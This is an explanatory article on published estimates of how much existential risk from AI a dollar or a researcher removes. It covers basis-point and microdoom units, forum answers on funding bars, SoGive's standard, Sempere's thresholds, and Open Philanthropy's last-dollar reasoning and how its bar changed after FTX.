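# Published estimates of how much AI risk a dollar or a researcher removes

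## What is being estimated, and in what units

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Foundations, individual researchers and a few economists have tried to estimate how far the probability of catastrophe falls when a funder spends another million dollars or one more person joins the field. Some have published estimates of the most a funder should pay for a given reduction in that probability. Many of these figures first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and the arithmetic is often short enough to check by hand. The figures differ by several orders of magnitude.

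The probability in question is existential risk, meaning the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) includes not only extinction but also a civilisation that stagnates for good, or one that develops its technology fully but in some irreparably bad form. A war that kills a billion people does not count if the survivors rebuild.

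Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found no uniform account of which events qualify as existential catastrophes, and several of the best-known calculations count only extinction because it is easier to model. A forecaster who also counts permanent rule by AI systems will start from a higher risk than one who counts only extinction, so two estimates can differ even with the same assumptions about the effect of spending.

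Bostrom treats the probability of catastrophe as a credence, the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the evidence now available, rather than a measured frequency. Saying that a grant "removed" some risk means that such an observer would think catastrophe a little less likely after learning that the work had been done.

### Basis points and microdooms

The changes at issue are small, so people who write about them use small units. A basis point, a term from finance, is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. Work that lowers a risk from 10% to 9.99% removes one basis point. Here is how a price of $1 million per basis point converts:

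| Amount of risk removed | As a probability | Cost at $1 million per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| One microdoom | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| One basis point | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
| One percentage point | 1 in 100 | $100 million |
| The whole of a 100% risk | 1 | $10 billion |

The last row restates the price on a different scale and is not an estimate of what it would cost to eliminate the risk. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is 100%, and the price of further reductions should rise as funders use up the cheap opportunities.

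Some authors report basis points per million dollars instead of dollars per basis point. The two are equivalent for a single number, but they can give different results when an author averages over uncertainty. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost $1 million or $100 million per basis point. Its average cost is $50.5 million per basis point. Its average yield is 0.505 basis points per million dollars, which converts to about $2 million per basis point. Both averages are correct, but the costs they imply differ by a factor of about 25.

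### The general form of an estimate

Nearly every calculation of this kind has the same skeleton, whatever its author calls the parts:

*risk removed per dollar = (risk at stake × share of it that the extra work removes × chance that the work would not have happened anyway) ÷ cost*

In an invented example, the risk is 10% and a project would remove a thousandth of it, or one basis point. There is an even chance someone else would have done the same work, so the expected reduction is half a basis point. If the project costs $5 million, the cost is $10 million per basis point, or $100,000 per microdoom. Because the terms are multiplied, a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the answer.

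In work on engineered pandemics, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) published a precursor of the formula in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They computed the cost of saving a year of life as C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost of the programme, N is the number of catastrophes expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes. They took C to be $250 billion, roughly the price of a century of health systems that meet minimum international standards, and assumed that this would cut extinction risk from biological weapons by 1%. They put the loss from extinction at about 10^16 life-years, counting the lives of all future generations.

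One of their models, which extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, gives a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. Without L, the same inputs give a price for risk reduction itself. N in that model is between 0.00005 and 0.00014, so reducing it by 1% for $250 billion removes 0.5 to 1.4 microdooms, at roughly $18 trillion to $50 trillion per basis point. (This somewhat understates the value of the health systems, which would also prevent many smaller outbreaks.) The same purchase can therefore look like a bargain per life-year and be far beyond any budget per basis point. The difference comes entirely from how many future lives the author counts, and a price per basis point doesn't depend on that number.

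Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula has no term for whether the work would have happened anyway. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a student's estimate of the value of an AI safety career, includes one. It multiplies a probability of AI catastrophe by an assumed 5% relative cut in risk for each doubling of cumulative research, assigns one person a share of that reduction, and then keeps 30% of the result because an equally good candidate might have filled the job. The author later found that the post had misreported a forecasting group's risk estimate and stopped vouching for the numbers, but the structure is sound. The author also acknowledges that its weakest parts are the share of risk that research removes, which nobody has measured, and the 30%, which is a judgement call.

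That last term covers two questions, which Thomas-Walters (2026) separates in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. The first is whether a graduate whom a training programme places in an AI safety job would have got there without the programme. The second is whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. If the answer to either is yes, the programme has added nobody to the field. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that some posts draw hundreds of applicants and still show a wide gap between the best candidate and the next, which suggests that the answer to the second question is not always yes.

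Three distinctions decide what a figure from this formula refers to.

The **average effect** is a field's total risk reduction divided by its number of researchers or dollars. The **marginal effect** is the reduction that one more researcher or dollar adds. A commenter on Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) pointed out that Taylor had divided the whole community's chance of averting disaster by its headcount, which gives an average rather than a marginal effect. The commenter noted that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would.

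**Absolute and relative reduction.** A 1% absolute reduction lowers a 10% risk to 9%, a drop of 100 basis points. A 1% relative reduction lowers the same 10% risk to 9.9%, a drop of 10 basis points. Basis points and microdooms always measure absolute reductions.

**Period and cumulative risk.** Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that a risk must be stated over a period of time. If each century carries a risk *r*, the risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, so a steady 1% per century comes to about 63% over a hundred centuries. Thorstad objects that some authors treat tiny cuts in the risk over all future time as easy to make. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to stay below about two in a million. People alive now can plausibly affect the risk in their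 own century and perhaps the next few, so estimates for AI usually cover a limited period, such as the years to 2100.

### Three things a dollar figure can mean

Nuño Sempere (2026) finds three kinds of claim in the statement "Reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth X dollars." The distinction appears in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote some years earlier for the charity analysts SoGive.

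On one reading, the value of reducing risk is the expected number of lives saved multiplied by the dollar value of a life. Sempere suggests $50,000 to $100,000 or more for each year of life. With eight billion people alive, reducing risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If each of those people has 40 years left, the reduction is worth between $1.6 trillion and $3.2 trillion, excluding future generations.

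Another reading compares reducing AI risk with giving to the best global health charities. It counts the same number of lives but values each at about $5,000, the lowest cost at which a donor can save a life elsewhere. Removing one basis point of risk is then worth $4 billion. If it costs more than that, a donor who cares only about people now alive would do better to buy malaria nets.

The third reading is the lowest price at which anyone can buy risk reduction, which doesn't depend on the value of a life. To estimate it, a donor divides the cost of the best projects still short of money by the risk they would remove.

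Sempere illustrates the gap between value and price with headphones. Good ones, Sempere estimates, bring $6,000 to $100,000 of benefit through better mental health and more productive work. If there were no other way to get them, $6,000 would be a fair price. But excellent headphones sell for less than $500, so a buyer who pays $6,000 because they are "worth it" wastes more than $5,500. Similarly, a basis point may be worth trillions, but a funder who pays $1 billion for one when another project would have delivered it for $10 million loses $990 million that could have bought more safety.

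The right reading depends on the decision. A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety needs the comparison with global health, while a donor choosing among existential-risk projects needs the lowest available price. Sempere suspects that people have confused the two and so overvalued projects aimed at the long-term future. The argument assumes that money is the limiting resource, though Sempere concedes in a footnote that it may not be. If skilled researchers are scarcer, the cheapest option may be unavailable, and paying more can then be sensible.

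The third reading covers both funding bars and estimated costs. A funding bar is the highest cost per basis point at which a funder would still make a grant. An estimated cost per basis point is a model's estimate of what the reduction costs, whether or not anyone would pay it. A funder with a limited budget can set its bar at the cost-effectiveness of its last dollar, the least cost-effective dollar it ever expects to spend, and refuse any grant that does worse. If the bar is $100 million per basis point and a model puts a project at $10 million, the project passes, and the tenfold gap is not a disagreement between the funder and the modeller.

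### Why no experiment can settle it

Medicine and global health answer questions like these with randomised trials, which give a treatment to randomly chosen people or villages and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. Sempere rates such trials as impossible for existential risk, because nobody can create several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each. Even if someone could, detecting a one-basis-point drop in risk, from 10% to 9.99%, would take about 140 million worlds in each arm at the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power).

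A trial would also not show how to divide credit among contributors. If a result needed a researcher, a funder and a government official, three separate trials would each credit one of them with all of it. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties might have joined, but calculating it would require comparing still more worlds. Sempere's rough substitute is to reduce an estimate in proportion to the number of people the result depended on.

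History does not fill the gap. Asteroids have at least left a record of past impacts, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no such record for extinction by disease, and Bostrom notes more generally that humanity has no history of surviving the dangers that new technology creates. Earth's survival so far is also weak evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, observe that anyone able to ask how likely destruction is must live somewhere that escaped it, however rare such places are.

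Estimates therefore rely on other kinds of evidence, each of which bears on a different part of the formula. For the risk at stake, authors use surveys of experts, older risk assessments and simple models. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used all three to estimate the same quantity. Their figures for N range from 0.0000016 to 0.02, a factor of more than 12,000, even though the danger they studied has far more recorded history than AI does.

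Some estimates use a countable intermediate output in place of the share of risk that extra work removes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses models built for the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, counts "quality-adjusted research years". Readers can use this count to rank student programmes, but to convert it into basis points, someone still has to decide how much risk a year of research removes.

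Randomised trials are possible when the question is narrow enough. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws on a trial of whether AI helps novices carry out biology laboratory tasks they could not manage without it. The trial provides useful evidence about one step on one path to catastrophe, but it does not estimate the probability of the catastrophe itself.

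Natural experiments could also help estimate what would have happened anyway. Training programmes score their applicants, so a researcher could compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it and see who is working in AI safety eighteen months later. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group. Most cohorts are small (60 people at MATS, one of the best-known programmes, and 12 to 16 at another), so a convincing study would probably have to pool several of them. The study would measure careers, and a commenter on the audit objected that the real benefit, lower existential risk, cannot be observed directly in the near term and that proxies for it may badly mislead.

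Estimators must therefore rely on judgement. Some ask experts for a number directly, or ask how many times better one project is than another and build a scale from the answers. Others borrow a benchmark from an existing funder or from charities' estimates of their own effect, though SoGive's *What does good look like for longtermism* warns that charities' estimates are likely to be biased. Sempere would use expert intuition only in moderation and prefers to break a project into steps and give each a probability. But those probabilities are also subjective, and Sempere admits that someone who pushes the method far enough may end up with an estimate they don't trust themselves.

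## What grantmakers and commentators say they would pay per basis point

In November 2021 Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much the movement should be willing to pay for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. Readers were to assume the money came from a sympathetic funder with ample cash on hand, such as Open Philanthropy. Several later funding thresholds and comparisons trace back to the resulting thread.

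Zhang wanted the number mainly to decide what to research. The philosopher Toby Ord had put this century's existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, and the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand, or ten basis points. If a funder would pay $100 million for a basis point, eliminating all asteroid risk is worth $1 million to it, and there is little reason to study ways of doing so that cost far more.

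He defined existential risk more broadly than usual, as any catastrophe that permanently leaves life originating on Earth with less than half the value it could otherwise have reached. Some respondents counted only extinction.

### Zhang's sliding scale

Zhang gave his own answer as a scale, which he called "very fragile". He would fund a project at about $100 million per basis point if further study was unlikely to change the estimate of its effect much. At $300 million, he leaned towards funding time-sensitive grants but wanted more research first on those that could wait. At about $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding but still favoured research and seed money, because the research might change the estimate and a richer movement might later lower its standards. Far above $10 billion, he would refuse, and he would usually advise against deep research too.

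A reader asked Zhang whether he would also pay $100,000 for a thousandth of a basis point, which is the same rate. He agreed in principle but did not know how anyone could get a robust estimate of such a small change. At that scale, the time spent finding and vetting a project is also a large part of its cost.

Zhang had reached the $100 million by working backwards from a single grant. He knew of an intervention that people in the movement had thought not worth funding a few years earlier and now thought worth funding, although nobody had learned anything very important about it in between. He inferred that the funding standard had changed, and that the project's cost per basis point should lie close to the new standard. He then raised the price a funder should accept, for two reasons. He suspected that he was more optimistic about this intervention than most grantmakers, so it probably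 removed less risk than he believed, and he expected more money to reach the movement than the current standard implied.

The method needs an estimate of how much risk that one grant removes. Zhang declined to name the grant when a reader asked, so nobody else can check the estimate.

He also mentioned a friend who had divided all the money in the movement by the remaining existential risk, applied a discount because the next dollar buys less than the average one, and arrived at similar or slightly smaller numbers. Dividing $50 billion, a figure that others in the thread used, by Ord's estimate of a one-in-six total risk this century gives $30 million per basis point. The discount would have to be about threefold to raise that to Zhang's $100 million.

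### The other answers

Vasco Grilo collected most of the answers in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* (2022) and added one that an anonymous person had sent privately. The table also includes Zach Stein-Perlman's answer, which Grilo left out.

| Who answered | Price per basis point | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Linchuan Zhang | $100 million, or $300 million if urgent | Worked back from one grant that had become fundable |
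| Oliver Habryka | About $1 billion | Gut estimate |
| Simon Skade | $154 million | Guessed how far risk would rise if the movement lost money |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | $25 million to $50 million | Looked for a price at which a trade in either direction felt bad |
| William Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | Worked back from a comparison between two charity funds |
| Anonymous | $100 million to $10 billion | None given |

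Two more participants based their estimates on the value of lives and got $3.5 billion and more than $70 billion. Commenters also cited Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved, which comes to $20 billion per basis point.

Habryka, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants in this area, thought the projects then being funded definitely cost less than $1 billion per basis point of risk removed. But he saw very little hope of scaling them up drastically without losing that cost-effectiveness, and money seemed plentiful compared with the movement's other constraints. His figure is therefore a guess about what a much larger budget would buy, rather than a judgement on the grants made in 2021.

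Skade put numbers on the same idea by supposing that the movement had $50 billion and guessing the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years if it lost some or all of the money. The right-hand column below shows the price per basis point that each successive loss implies.

| Money lost | Risk over 100 years | Implied price per basis point for this slice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
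| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | $136 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | $111 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $83 million |
| All $50 billion | 17% | $60 million |

Skade used only the $2 billion step, reasoning that a movement short of money would cut its least useful spending first. That last $2 billion reduces risk by 13 basis points, at $154 million per basis point. The average over the whole $50 billion is about $71 million. Skade therefore suspected that most existing grants cost less than $154 million per basis point, and recommended funding every grant that did. The arithmetic is correct, but every number in the middle column is a guess, and the result depends on distinguishing a 10% risk from a 10.13% risk.

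Stein-Perlman began at $50 million of well-directed money, or $100 million allowing for the fact that not all spending is so well directed. He then considered the reverse trade and decided he would absolutely not take $100 million away from organisations working on the long-term future in exchange for one basis point, so he lowered his price to $25 million of well-directed money or $50 million of typical spending. He suspected that other people's answers, like his first one, were too high because they had asked themselves what sum they would feel comfortable saying could buy a basis point, which builds in a safety margin. Zhang had used almost those words about his $100 million. Zhang replied that he felt much better about taking money from Open Philanthropy's reserves than from organisations already at work, which suggests that the answer partly depends on whose money people imagine spending.

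### Kiely's "wrong method"

William Kiely assumed his conclusion and calculated what followed, and said so. His starting point was a remark by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who expected grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants from a sister fund for global health. The rest takes a few lines:

1. The global health fund does as much good as saving a young child's life for every $4,250 it spends.
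2. At that price, saving the 800,000 present lives that a basis point represents would cost $3.4 billion.
3. If the Long-Term Future Fund is 10 times as cost-effective, it does the same good for $340 million. If it is 100 times as cost-effective, it needs only $34 million.

The calculation adds no information about how the fund's grants affect existential risk beyond what is in Todd's multiplier. The other steps only convert the multiplier into different units.

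Kiely also counted only people who would die in the extinction event. If Todd was thinking of future generations as well, part of the 10-to-100-fold advantage comes from them, so the fund could have that advantage while removing much less risk, and the cost per basis point would be higher. If, for illustration, future people made each basis point worth ten times as much as the 800,000 present lives, the same multiplier would imply $340 million to $3.4 billion per basis point. Most people who prefer the Long-Term Future Fund care about future generations, so Kiely's range is probably too low even if Todd was right.

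### From a thread to a standard

The prices run from $25 million to about $1 billion, a factor of 40, excluding the anonymous range and the answers based on the value of lives. That is fairly close agreement for a quantity nobody has measured, but it is weak evidence. The few people who answered chose to do so, belonged to one movement, and could read each other's replies (Stein-Perlman's refers to Zhang's by name). The same opinion could also easily have been counted twice. Zhang reported that a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund had privately given similar numbers, and a reader asked whether this was Habryka, who had also posted an answer, but it was someone else.

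People nonetheless began to use the answers as a benchmark. Grilo took the median of six answers, including the anonymous one and Open Philanthropy's, and got 2.17 basis points per billion dollars, or about $460 million per basis point. The median of an even number of answers is the average of the middle two, so it depends on the units. Averaging in dollars per basis point instead gives about $650 million. Adding Stein-Perlman's answer lowers the median to $300 million.

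Grilo used this bar to judge a climate fund run by Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors. He estimated that the fund removes 0.64 basis points per billion dollars, about a third of the bar, and staff at Founders Pledge agreed that climate work is not among the best ways to reduce existential risk. The estimate is very uncertain because it is the mean of a simulation, and a few very optimistic draws account for most of that mean. The median is about a hundred times lower.

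A commenter pointed out that the list mixed two kinds of funding bar, because the forum answers seemed to be about grants at the time and Open Philanthropy's figure was about the last dollar it would spend. Grilo thought the gap was due more to Open Philanthropy having meant its figure to be conservative.

In 2023 SoGive compiled a list of estimates that overlapped with Grilo's but included Stein-Perlman and the very high figures that Sempere had derived from the value of the future. The median was $1 billion per basis point, and the medians of the low and high ends of people's ranges were $100 million and $5.17 billion. SoGive converted the $1 billion to pounds and tentatively suggested £750 million per basis point as a "Gold Standard" for charities that aim to protect the long-term future. A donor who found nothing that cheap could keep the money until a better option appeared.

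This was stricter than SoGive's standard for global health, which is £5,000 per life. That standard would justify paying £4 billion for a basis point even if only people now alive count. SoGive's first explanation was that the commenters had marked their numbers down for uncertainty. A simpler explanation, raised in the comments on its post, was that the answers reflected what a limited budget could buy, while the £4 billion reflects what the reduction is worth.

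SoGive did not think its figures were robust enough for the most important decisions and recommended a proper survey of funders, charities and experts. It also doubted that anyone could reliably tell how much risk a single project removes, and suggested applying the standard to broad categories of work instead. The £750 million figure is therefore of little use in an ordinary grant decision, where the donor is accepting or rejecting a single application.

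### The 0.01% Fund

In *.01% Fund* (2022), Zhang proposed a grant programme based on his range. It would look for projects that could remove at least one basis point of risk if everything went well, at $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, including the cost of the people involved. The fund would provide only seed money, between $30,000 and $10 million, to projects that had coherent models and no obvious flaws or serious risk of doing harm. Larger funders could take over the successful ones.

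Zhang complained that the grant applications he saw rarely explained clearly how success would reduce existential risk, and never estimated the size of the reduction. He thought a published target would push applicants to be more ambitious and give grantmakers practice in checking quantitative claims. He expected some bad models and joked that the fund might support projects that collectively claimed to save ten Earths. But he thought verbal arguments for grants were exaggerated in the same way without anyone noticing, and that overfunding at the seed stage was cheap because later funders would examine projects more closely.

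The fund would mostly have avoided AI, because Zhang thought people understood AI risk too poorly for such a target to be much use. Asked in the comments to list some existing projects and the risk each removed, he replied that he had no effectiveness model on hand for any of them. He added that people could not say with confidence whether past AI work had raised or lowered the risk. He was more hopeful about large engineering projects aimed at one identifiable danger. If a project removed a twentieth of a 3% risk, it would reduce risk by 15 basis points, which at his range would be worth $1.5 billion to $15 billion.

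Another commenter pointed out a problem with measuring risk reduction in basis points. Suppose a project eliminates a 1% risk of extinction from disease. If there are no other risks, it removes 100 basis points. If there is also an independent 99% risk from something else, total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%, which is only one basis point. The project raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1% in relative terms in both cases, but a funder paying a fixed price per basis point would pay a hundred times as much in the safer world. Zhang accepted that this might matter and said he had chosen basis points partly for simplicity. For someone who thinks AI is very likely to end in catastrophe, the effect is large enough that most work on other risks would cost more per basis point than the fixed price.

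The fund never started. By September 2022 Zhang had no real plans to launch it.

### Whether any grant meets the bar

In August 2022, Eli Lifland used the fund's range in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* to compare existential-risk work with global health, counting only people now alive. He divided $100 million to $1 billion by the 800,000 lives that a basis point represents and got $125 to $1,250 per life saved. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, put the cost of saving a life through the best of them at $4,500. On these figures, existential-risk work saves 3.6 to 36 times as many lives per dollar.

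Joshua TM, who helped lead biosecurity grantmaking at the philanthropic adviser Effective Giving, objected that Lifland had used a proposed threshold as if it were a measured cost. A proposal that GiveWell recommend charities that save a life for $500 would not show that such charities exist. Likewise, Zhang's willingness to pay $100 million for a basis point does not show that any project can achieve one at that price, or that past grants came close. Joshua TM suspected that the threshold was based on estimates for particular interventions, and thought readers needed to see them. If those interventions worked by helping civilisation recover from a disaster, billions might still die in it, and the estimate of 800,000 lives saved per basis point would be too high.

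Another commenter answered that the division needed no assumption about future people, which is correct but does not answer the objection. Zhang replied that he had set the threshold by asking how much money people focused on existential risk had and how to allocate it sensibly. He conceded a moderate penalty because some of the interventions he liked best did concern recovery, but he did not think Lifland's use of the numbers was clearly wrong. He thought the main question was how heavily to penalise a lack of rigour, since GiveWell's analyses rest on years of work, while much of his own figure came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking and a few days of less careful thought and conversation.

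In practice, a bar can give some indication of cost. If a funder spends its whole budget while rejecting every project that costs more than $100 million per basis point, then by its own estimates it has found enough projects at or below that price to use up the budget. Skade and Habryka were trying to imagine that situation. But the conclusion depends on how accurately the funder estimates the risk each grant removes, and Zhang had no such estimates on hand for existing projects.

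### The warning about cascades, and a later set of bars

On 21 September 2022 Zhang added a note to both the question and the fund proposal, calling the range "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust". He worried that a secondary literature or large decisions built on it would produce information cascades, in which people adopt an earlier figure instead of working out their own and later readers mistake the repetition for independent agreement. He still thought the numbers were not crazy, partly because other people had independently arrived at similar ones. By then, his best guess was that reducing existential risk costs more than the range implied. He also thought overspending on marginal projects does more harm than underspending, which was a reason to keep the bar strict.

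By the time of the warning, other estimates already relied on Zhang's. Lifland took his cost per life directly from the fund proposal, and Grilo's median used the $300 million from Zhang's scale. Sempere reports that Thomas Kwa, another participant in these discussions, worked back from Zhang's estimate to write a private list of prices for many things the movement might buy. SoGive's standard came ten months after the warning and quoted it. These four sets of figures are not fully independent, because each relies at least partly on Zhang's judgement of a grant he would not name.

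Sempere has since replaced his 2021 answer, which began at $70 billion, with two thresholds that do not depend on the value of a life. For the lower one, he supposes that everyone who funds existential-risk work spends everything they have, $3 billion to $15 billion, and that this eliminates a total risk of 7% to 30%. This works out at about $5.4 million per basis point. That would be a good outcome, so a funder should be eager to back any project at that price or less. For the upper one, he imagines humanity's greatest plausible effort, in which 10 to 100 million people are paid $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years and bring a 100% risk down to zero. This comes to roughly $3 billion per basis point. Sempere would reject a project that costs more, because it would be too inefficient to solve the problem even if all of humanity supported it, though he grants that a limit on what humanity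 could spend does not strictly bind a small donor.

Nearly all the 2021 prices fall between these two bars, so the bars don't settle whether to fund a project at those prices. For projects in that range, Sempere suggests a comparison with technical AI safety research, which he thinks could absorb more money. His model of the cost of that research has a median of about $27 million per basis point and a range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. If the median is right, a donor who pays Zhang's $100 million per basis point could get the same risk reduction from safety research for little more than a quarter of the price.

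## How large funders set their bars, and how the bars have moved

A donor who follows Sempere's advice has to find the cheapest risk reduction available today. A foundation that plans to give for decades also has to consider grants nobody has proposed yet, because money it spends this year won't be available for a better project in ten years. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, called its work on this problem the "last dollar project". Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

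### Last-dollar reasoning

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained the reasoning in an early 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. A funder that picks its best grants first gets less from each further dollar, so it should expect its last dollar to do the least good. A grant today uses money that the funder would otherwise have spent last, since it would make the better grants anyway. The funder should therefore make every grant that does more good per dollar than its last dollar would, and save the rest of its money.

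Suppose a hypothetical funder has $300 million to spend over its lifetime and earns no interest. It ranks the grants available now and those it expects later, with the lowest cost per unit of risk reduction first.

| When the grant is available | Size | Cost per basis point | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $50 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Later | $100 million | $20 million | $150 million |
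| Now | $50 million | $40 million | $200 million |
| Later | $100 million | $60 million | $300 million |
| Now | $50 million | $150 million | $350 million |
| Later | $100 million | $200 million | $450 million |

The funder's money runs out at $60 million per basis point, so it makes today's grants at $10 million and $40 million per basis point and turns down the one at $150 million, even though it still has $200 million in the bank. If a new donor gives it another $50 million, it can afford the grant at $150 million per basis point. If it loses $100 million in a market crash, it can go no higher than $40 million per basis point.

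Grantmakers think of the bar as a minimum amount of good per dollar, so a higher bar means a lower maximum price per basis point. In their terms, the bar fell when the donor appeared and rose after the crash. The bar can also rise when the funder's wealth hasn't changed. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains that strong new opportunities crowd out grants that used to be just good enough.

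A real funder earns interest on the money it keeps, and its giving opportunities change. Cotra described a model for global health in which the fortune grows by a fixed percentage each year, while good opportunities shrink by another fixed percentage as other donors take them up and the world gets richer. In this model, the best policy is to give away a constant fraction of the money every year. That fraction can be anywhere from zero to as much as possible.

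For AI, she instead thought the best opportunities would probably come five or ten years before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society. A funder that spends earlier than that knows less about what will be needed, and later events may cancel out the effects of its work. If it waits longer, so much other money may have arrived that each dollar achieves less.

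### The $200 trillion estimate

To use the rule, a funder needs some idea of how much good its last dollar will do. In global health, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, provided Open Philanthropy with a minimum. Its recipients are about 100 times poorer than the average American, so a dollar does roughly 100 times as much for them, and there are enough of them that the charity could absorb all of Open Philanthropy's money before returns fell much. Cotra looked for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism" (longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is the main priority). It had to be one large project on existential risk that could absorb all the money at a reasonable rate of return.

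Nobody could be confident that work on AI risk would absorb billions of dollars, because the field was small and much of its work was thinking, which is cheap. Biotechnology is expensive and already employs many people whom a funder could redirect, so Open Philanthropy instead chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Developing a vaccine or antiviral and starting to distribute it took several months to a year, and Cotra thought heavy spending could cut this to a month or a few weeks. The money might pay for stockpiles of vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, or for tools that sequence a new virus on the spot and help predict which molecules will bind to it.

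The estimate assumes that civilisation will develop this ability eventually and that the spending only brings the date forward. If the ability arrives in 2040 instead of 2041, the spending removes some fraction of one year's existential risk from disease. Cotra put the cost at billions of dollars for a small fraction of a world saved, which scales to $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk removed.

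Cotra did not give the inputs, but some that fit are easy to find. If disease carries an existential risk of 2% per century, or two basis points a year, and the new technology would remove a quarter of it, then a year's head start removes half a basis point, which would cost $10 billion at her rate. Cotra thought the $200 trillion result quite good on a cosmic scale, since it was less than two years of gross world product.

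One participant in Zhang's 2021 thread mistook the $20 billion estimate for Open Philanthropy's funding bar and could not reconcile it with the grants Open Philanthropy was making. As a bar, it would be 20 to 200 times looser than Zhang's own range. The mistake is easy to make because the estimate came from the last dollar project, and in theory the value of the last dollar is the bar. But Open Philanthropy had aimed for a conservative estimate, and it contains no figure for AI. Open Philanthropy expected to spread its money over several areas and already thought AI work was more cost-effective than the pathogen research.

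Cotra estimated the least good that Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do. If that dollar does at least as much good as the pathogen research, Open Philanthropy should reject any project that costs more than $20 billion per basis point. A project that costs $5 billion per basis point may still do less good than the last dollar, so the estimate gives no reason to fund it. To approve grants, a funder needs to know the most good its last dollar could do.

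Open Philanthropy wanted the number for a different decision, how to divide its fortune between the long-term future and the people and animals alive now. Health charities could use all of the money. If existential-risk work ran out of worthwhile projects after half the money was spent, spending the rest on it would be a waste even by a longtermist's standards. The estimate suggests that worthwhile projects would not run out, at least for someone who counts future generations. For someone who counts only people alive now, $20 billion per basis point works out to $25,000 per life saved, five times what the best health charities need to save a life.

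Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she had started on a second estimate, which would be a best guess rather than a minimum. It would focus on AI and split the money among about ten interventions. Open Philanthropy's later announcements about its bar don't include a figure from it.

### The bar rises after FTX

At the time of the interview, longtermist grants were limited by a shortage of projects rather than money. Open Philanthropy was finding far fewer projects than it would have liked, and wanted to fund basically everything that was more cost-effective than its last dollar of spending. The FTX Foundation, whose backers ran a cryptocurrency exchange, then quickly became another major funder. When the exchange collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy announced that it would have to raise its bar.

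Open Philanthropy had several reasons to raise its bar. Projects that had relied on FTX would now need money from elsewhere, so it would have more applications to choose from. Its own capital had shrunk over the previous year, partly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. The field had also grown. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much stricter to be. It acknowledged that it had no "crisp formalization" of the bar, only general guidance about which requests grantmakers should fund generously, consider carefully or reject.

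One commenter argued that a funder that expects its bar to fall should probably lower it now. On that view, a temporary shortage of money does not justify temporarily high standards, because the funder can draw on its savings until new donors appear. A large unexpected loss should still raise the bar somewhat.

In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky described how Open Philanthropy had set the new bar. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, by asking which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. They split some grants into parts, since the first million dollars may help a project much more than the second.

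They also estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. At a 5% return, extending the period from 20 to 50 years lowers annual spending by only about a third, from about 8% of the fund's starting value to about 5.5%.

Finally, staff divided the ranking into tiers and looked for a cut-off that gave a sensible level of spending, with room for it to roughly double. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. By value, about 40% of the previous 18 months' grants would have reached tier 4 or better, and about 70% would have reached tier 5 or better. Karnofsky estimated that 55% would have qualified under the new rules, though he did not think the other 45% had been bad grants.

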